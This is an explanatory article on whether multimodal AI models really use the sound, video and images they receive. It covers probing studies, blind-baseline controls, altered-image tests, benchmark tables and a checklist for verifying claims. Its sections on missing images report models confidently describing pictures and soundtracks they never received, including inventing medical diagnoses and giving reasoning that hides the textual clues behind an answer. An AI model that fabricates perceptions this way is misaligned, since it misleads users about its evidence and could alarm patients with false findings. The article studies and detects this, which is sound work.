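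Measurements inside Qwen3-Omni suggest that the model had recorded roughly when things happened in each stream, but its vectors didn't place simultaneous sounds and pictures close together. A linear probe estimated elapsed time with an average error of 9.0 seconds from the sound vectors and 5.7 seconds from the picture vectors, compared with about 31 seconds when the labels were shuffled. But in the version trained only on answers, the picture vector closest to a given sound vector came from the same interval in only 13.4% of cases. With SyncRA, the figure was 96.9%.

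Xu and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on these vectors. They ran each model on a video with its scenes exchanged, then copied only the picture vectors from the window in which the phrase is spoken into a run on the original video. This flipped 93% of answers from the SyncRA model and 83% from the model trained only on answers.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely show whether a model has learned to match sound and picture over the correct intervals. On Daily-Omni, a general test of video with sound, the SyncRA version of Qwen3-Omni scored 78.95%, and a control version that had learned to match the wrong intervals scored 78.78%. However, the control version scored only 31.0% on the swap test.

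Xu and colleagues designed SyncRA to link sounds to the scenes that accompany them, and they say that detecting timing errors is outside its scope. The gains therefore don't show that a model trained this way would report that a soundtrack is late.

### Where sound and picture meet inside the model

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) traced the sound and picture streams by blocking attention, mainly in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They used multiple-choice questions about speakers, such as what a man says just before he puts on a red jacket.

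Sound and image tokens exchanged information in the early and middle layers. Blocking this exchange made the right answer less likely on questions that required matching speech to an action, but had little effect on questions that could be answered from the pictures alone. In the middle layers, information from both sound and image tokens moved to the words of the question, and in the late layers it moved from those words to the last position. Other researchers found the same indirect route for still pictures. Multiple-choice prompts may make this route more likely, as they do for photographs.

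Attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but this had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers blocked all text from attending to the sound and the video from that layer on, accuracy changed only from 42.24% to 42.52%. Most of the late attention went to sink tokens, which attract attention without supplying useful information.

Another limit is that the question comes after the video, so asking "Is this in sync?" can't change how the sound and image tokens exchange information. The model can make a new comparison only while it processes the question and generates the answer, using whatever timing details those tokens already contain. It therefore has to learn to keep these details for every video, including the many where nobody asks about timing.

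### Teaching models to check

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on edited clips in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on correct answers, then used preference training, in which each example has a better and a worse answer. In one pair, the better answer says that the fall happens at about 5.0 seconds but the impact is heard at 3.1 seconds, and the worse one says that they are synchronised. The loss in the second stage is

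L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave at the start of the stage, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The 10,000 examples in this stage included ordinary videos to keep the model from losing other abilities.

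| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony, the researchers' own test | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Synchrony, VGGSoundSync | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Video-MME (general video) | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| LVBench (long video) | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| WorldSense (video with sound) | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Daily-Omni (video with sound) | 68.2% | 67.9% |

The first stage alone raised the score on the researchers' own test to 73.9%. The gain was smaller on VGGSoundSync, which other researchers built, suggesting that part of the improvement is specific to the kind of clip used in training. But the gain there was still 20 points, too much to be explained by familiarity with one set of accidents.

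The frame rate is therefore unlikely to explain why Qwen3-Omni missed two-second shifts, since the same model learned to detect many of them. A better explanation is that ordinary training didn't require checking whether sound and picture matched. It's less clear which part of the model improved, because the first training stage adjusted all its weights and may have changed the encoders too.

Learning to detect one kind of mismatch doesn't teach a model to detect the others. Training on shifts alone only slightly improved detection of muted and swapped clips. After the researchers added some muted and swapped examples, average accuracy across the three kinds of edit was 28 points higher than at the start. *AVID* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-Omni got much better at finding inconsistencies after fine-tuning on them.

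Zhang and colleagues had less success with Gemma 4 E4B. Training raised its score on their synchrony test from 46.9% to 57.6%, just above the 55.6% it would get by always answering "out of sync". They kept its encoders fixed during training, and the model receives only the first 30 seconds of a clip, while the typical clip in this test lasts 50 seconds. On a separate set of development clips, the trained model scored highest, 61.6%, when given only one frame every eight seconds, so it probably relied on something other than precise timing, such as sound that didn't fit the scene.

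Real mismatches are often more complicated than a constant delay. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Time Shifts*, point out that an AI-generated video may have the sound of shattering glass when a plastic cup lands on a carpet, which shifting the audio would not correct. They trained a model on people's preferences between generated soundtracks for the same video.

For *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) collected professional ratings of 80,000 clips with AI-generated picture and sound. For speech, the rank correlation between Qwen3-Omni's judgments and people's was 0.363 as released and 0.695 after training on these ratings. Qian and colleagues' model reached only 0.049 on the same clips, so learning from one collection of generated errors didn't prepare it for another. A specialised model with 1.6 billion parameters, first trained to match sound and picture in real videos,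 reached 0.797, outperforming the retrained Qwen3-Omni, which has about 19 times as many parameters.

### Signs of progress in newer models

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that require both sound and picture. In the group that includes linking a sound to its visible source, human experts answered 97.8% correctly, Gemini 3.7 Flash 85.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 67.1% and Qwen3-Omni 28.6%. Gemini 4 Argon is newer than Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a newer model isn't always better at this.

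The models also had to give the times of the evidence. For each question, the stricter of two scores is

B = s × min(IoU_sound, IoU_picture)

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and IoU is the time shared by the model's intervals and the experts' divided by the total time that either covers. On the same group of questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 49.1% and the experts 95.8%. It often found the right answer without locating both pieces of evidence precisely.

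MiMo-V2.5, which Wen and colleagues also tested, scored 56.8% across all EvaOmni questions with both sound and video, 30.0% with sound alone and 26.8% with video alone. Hu and colleagues had revised questions that models could answer from one stream, so lower scores with only one stream were likely. But the model clearly used the soundtrack when the question required it, even though it described sounds for nearly all of the muted clips.

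Another benchmark, *Omni2Web* (2026), measures how well models build websites from video with sound. Shifting the soundtrack by five seconds lowered one of its task scores by 11.65 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.73 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, although it still contained every word. Both models therefore rely on what is on screen when someone speaks. The lower scores don't show whether either model noticed the mismatch.

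## When does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

A model that describes a thud in a silent clip has guessed the sound from the picture. Models can also guess what a picture shows from the question alone, and such guesses are often right. How much a right answer proves depends on how likely it was without the image:

R = P(right answer | the model uses the image) / P(right answer | the model ignores the image)

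Let R be the probability that the model answers correctly using the image, divided by the probability that it answers correctly without it. If R is close to 1, a correct answer is little or no evidence that the model used the image. For example, if the model is shown a photograph of an ordinary ostrich and asked how many legs it has, "two" is the likely answer with or without the photograph. If the right answer to a question is equally often yes and no, R is at most 2. If the question asks for a random four-digit number on a sign, R can be as high as 10,000.

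### Taking the image away

To estimate the lower probability, researchers ask the same questions without the image, which gives a blind baseline. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two replies as

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image and q the question. The study compares the two replies to label each answer as image-based or not, then tests whether a probe can predict that label from the model's vectors. It treats the label as a proxy, since nobody can observe directly that a model ignored a picture it received. Two matching replies don't prove it either. A model that counted the ostrich's legs would give the same number as one that guessed.

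The controls also differ in what they remove. If the image is missing, the model may detect this and decline to answer. A plain grey picture keeps image tokens in the sequence, but few training pictures look like it. A different photograph of the same kind avoids both problems. All three controls can show only that the answer depends on something in the picture. Showing that it depends on the legs requires changing only the legs.

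### Blind scores on well-known benchmarks

Models were already getting good scores without seeing the images in 2024. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from that year, MMStar, in which a model got 42.9% on the college-level test MMMU without any pictures. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the test, excludes questions that text-only models could solve.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, by sending the questions without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and 60 to 99% on individual benchmarks.

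These percentages make the models look more dependent on guessing than they are, because some blind answers are right by pure chance. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% with the scans, tossing a coin would keep 71% of that. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing rate g from both scores:

share kept = (blind score − g) / (normal score − g)

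For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model answered correctly without images. The fifth column below shows the formula's results for these numbers, with g set to 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept above guessing | With images, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 45% | 67.1% |
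| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 57% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 35% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% | 23.2% |

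The images raised every score by 17 to 40 points. Asadi and colleagues write that the models always scored more points without the images than they gained from adding them. According to the counts, this is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy tests, where the images added 39.9 and 36.7 points.

The last column comes from a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the three models answered correctly without its image. It removed 74 to 77% of each test. Chance also explains much of this. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of the questions.

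On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the models got 67 to 73% right with images, although all three had missed these same questions without them. A second run without images would get some right by luck, but far fewer, so this is good evidence that the models use the images. MicroVQA gives the opposite impression, because GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. However, the cleaning keeps questions on which the obvious guess is wrong, and GPT-5.1 probably often gave that guess even with the image.

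A model can sometimes answer questions about an image from their wording alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On the held-out part of the test, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on half a million of the test's questions. The result shows that the questions contain strong clues, but not that the multimodal models relied on them.

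When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three tests than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. The researchers suggest that the model works in a different mode when it answers as if there were a picture. They didn't examine its vectors to check this, and the extra instruction might have just made the model more cautious. Either way, a control that asks for a guess can understate how well a model does without the image.

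### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models describe a missing image. They wrote 200 questions, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without pictures. They counted a reply only if it described visual details and expressed no doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such replies more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to 90 to 100% for most models when the prompts included extra instructions that testers commonly add.

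The replies included licence plates, expiry dates and medical findings. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. It diagnosed diseases more often than it said "normal" or found nothing to diagnose. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. If an upload fails without an error message, a user could receive an alarming diagnosis even though the model never received the image.

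Asadi and colleagues distinguish describing a missing picture from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to a picture it did receive. When the picture is missing, the model can invent a scan, describe it and still choose the right option because the question made that option likely.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

If a picture contradicts what people normally see, a guess from general knowledge will be wrong, so a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model used the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made such pictures by adding a leg to 91 animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to chessboards. They also changed flags, chess pieces and optical illusions.

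Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures, and only 1.01% on those of birds with a third leg. In about nine in ten errors, the models gave the familiar answer. A perfect score on the originals was therefore almost no evidence that the models had counted.

Some of the variations suggest why the models made errors. Changing the image resolution made little difference, so the extra legs were probably not too small to detect. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, while writing the brand name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6. On part of the test, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but even longer reasoning lowered it again.

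A model can use the image and still answer wrongly. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of dots in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models often gave the number that would have continued the pattern. That answer was wrong, but they could only have got it from the image, because no model could know these grids from its training.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look different because of the circles around them. When the researchers made the two circles different sizes, the models still tended to give the textbook answer that they are equal. This error came from what the models had learned about the illusion, not from the surrounding circles that mislead people.

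Vo and colleagues' 17% figure comes from tests of models that are now well over a year old, so it shouldn't be applied to current ones. Researchers were still studying the bias a year later, in *CounterCount* (2026).

### Simple shapes and children's puzzles

Another way to make guessing useless is to ask about shapes that have no usual answer. *Vision language models are blind* tests models on drawings made from scratch. According to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), a model has to count how many times two lines cross, name a circled letter, follow a coloured path on a subway map, or decide whether two circles touch. Vo and colleagues report that the models of 2024 scored 58% on average. Worked examples and written reasoning did not help those models.

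*Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues, 2025) used a method from cognitive science to test geometry separately from general knowledge. Models did worse than both adults in the United States and adults without formal education from an Amazonian indigenous group. The models handled some concepts better than others and had trouble with tasks that required mentally rotating a shape.

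BabyVision, from January 2026, has 388 questions on skills that children develop early, such as spotting differences and following a line through a tangle. Most require a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one, which makes lucky guesses rarer. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20% behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. On line-following questions, it scored 13.2%, compared with 89.5% for adults.

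Half a year later the overall gap had almost closed for models that could run code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the July announcement of an open-weight model, compares it with two commercial ones:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with Python | 90.5 | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| ZeroBench, without tools | 23.0 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| ZeroBench, with Python | 46.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
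| PerceptionBench | 57.2 | 59.7 | 58.5 |

Leading AI systems are no longer far behind young children on these puzzles. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better use of image tokens, because some of it may come from programs that trace a line or compare two shapes pixel by pixel. Access to Python doubled Fable 5's score on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. The ZeroBench scores are generous because they count a question as solved if any of five attempts is right.

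Models still make many errors on PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual skills, though the table has no human score for comparison. Newer models also make errors on specialist charts. In the chart-reading results on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

### Do such models see?

Some researchers infer from errors like these that the models do not see. *Vision language models are blind* makes the claim in its title. Chen and colleagues concluded from the BabyVision scores that models "still lack fundamental visual primitives". Asadi and colleagues write that these systems can "appear to see when they do not", but add that they aren't claiming models never use images.

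One difficulty with this inference is that scores can change quickly. If a score of 49.7% on BabyVision was evidence that models lacked the basics of vision, 90.5% is evidence that systems with a code tool have most of them. A second difficulty is that people also make systematic visual errors, and nobody concludes that they are blind. Whether an error counts against seeing depends on its source. An error that depends on what the picture shows, as with the patterned grids, is compatible with seeing, but giving the same wrong answer whatever the picture shows counts against it, at least for that task.

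Others define seeing by what a system can do. The neuroscientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, described it as finding out from images what is in the world and where it is. By that standard, a model sees to the extent that it reliably names, counts and locates things. The cleaned MMMU-Pro scores are some evidence that models do this, but their errors on the five-legged dogs suggest otherwise. People who think that seeing requires conscious experience will reject this definition, and the tests here cannot settle that disagreement because they measure only how a system uses information.

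Another view is that the question has to be answered separately for each ability. Researchers who test abilities separately come closest to this view. Kosoy and colleagues tested geometry, and Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2025) tested standard computer vision tasks in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* The results are uneven. In the November 2026 figures from *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), the software company Roboflow's own comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 100 on identifying things, 71.6 on counting and 67.4 on locating objects. The ranking of models can also reverse. GPT-5.2 did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision overall, but it got 31.6% right on the line-following task, more than twice as many as Gemini 3 Pro.

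This view fits the evidence best, because it doesn't require success at one task to make up for failure at another. Its drawback is that abilities can be divided into narrower ones almost without end. For example, a model may be able to count apples on a table but not the legs of a dog in an altered image.

### "It only gets tokens, so it cannot see"

This argument depends on the unstated premise that nothing which works from encoded signals can see. If that were true, people couldn't see either. A human eye has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, but only about a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain. These fibres carry electrical pulses that encode features such as contrast and colour differences, not a picture. There are no light-sensitive cells where the nerve leaves the eye, and people rarely notice the gap because the brain fills it in from the surroundings.

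The comparison refutes the argument but doesn't prove that models see. The relevant questions are then what the encoding keeps and how the system uses it. A narrower version of the argument is sound, since no model can read small print that resizing has erased.

People move their eyes several times a second to sample the parts of a scene they need. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing consists in this kind of skilled exploration. On their account, a model that processes one fixed set of tokens lacks something important, though it would come closer to seeing if it could crop, enlarge and look again.

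### What a model's own report is worth

Asking a model what it saw doesn't reliably show whether it used the image. The model answers this question as it answers any other, by predicting likely text, and doesn't consult a record of its input. It can therefore give a plausible description even if there was no picture.

Asadi and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning about missing images looked no different from their reasoning about real ones. The models rarely mentioned the clues in the question that could have led them to the answer, and instead described a picture that would support it. Even the text-only X-ray model wrote such explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

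The ratio R also applies to a model's reports of what it sees. If a model describes a picture confidently every time it receives one, and 60% of the time when it doesn't, a confident description has an R of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. If the 60% rises to 90%, R is only 1.1. Reports about sound have the same weakness. GPT-5.5, for example, estimated the delay of a soundtrack it had not received. A model's statement that it can't see an image is also weak evidence that no image information reached its answer. InternVL2 often said it couldn't see images when researchers had blocked only one of the routes by which that information reached its answer.

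A correct answer is strong evidence that the model used the image or video if it includes something the model could not have guessed. For example, if a model correctly reads out a random code from the last frame of a video, the code almost certainly reached the model. The evidence would be no stronger if the model added "I can see it clearly".

Software can also check for missing evidence by sending the request a second time without the image and comparing the two replies. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images that used such comparisons no longer described images it hadn't received, and that its diagnoses stayed as accurate as before.

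### Checking the claim "the model watched the video and understood it"

Suppose a user uploads the ten-second clip in which a cat knocks a glass off a table between 3.2 and 3.7 seconds. The user asks, "What happens?", and the model replies that a cat pushed a glass off the table and it broke with a loud crash. The question is neutral, unlike "Why did the cat break the glass?", which would have revealed most of the answer.

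| Part of the claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The video reached the model | Check the request, the usage record and any log | Tokens for frames, and for sound if the claim includes it |
| The frames show the push | Compare frame times with the event | At least two frames between 3.2 and 3.7 seconds |
| The answer depends on the video | Ask again with no video, then with a different clip | The model declines, or describes the other clip |
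| It depends on who pushed the glass | Use a second version in which a hand does it | "A cat" for one version, "a hand" for the other |
| The model used the order of events | Shuffle the frames, then play them backwards | It no longer reports the same sequence |
| The model used the sound | Mute the clip, then swap its soundtrack | It reports silence, then the new sound |
| It matched sound with picture | Move the sound by two seconds and ask about timing | It reports the shift, and no shift in the original |
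| It understood the event | Ask about causes, and about versions with unusual outcomes | Right answers for both usual and unusual versions |

At one frame per second, the claim fails in the second row because no frame shows the push. The fourth test is unfair at that rate, because no model could tell the two versions apart if the cat sits by the table in both and the hand appears only between sampled frames. The user has to raise the rate to at least 4 frames per second before running that test.

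One pair of clips is also too few, since a model that chose at random between "cat" and "hand" would get both clips right a quarter of the time. It would get all of five such pairs right only once in 1,024 (4⁵) attempts on average.

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because general knowledge is enough to explain why a glass breaks when it falls. A clip in which the glass lands on a cushion and stays whole is a better test. The model should answer that the glass survived, that the cushion is the reason, and that the glass would probably have broken on a stone floor. Correct answers to all three questions, over many such clips, would support the claim that the model understands falling objects in videos, but not that it understands a chess game or an argument between two people.
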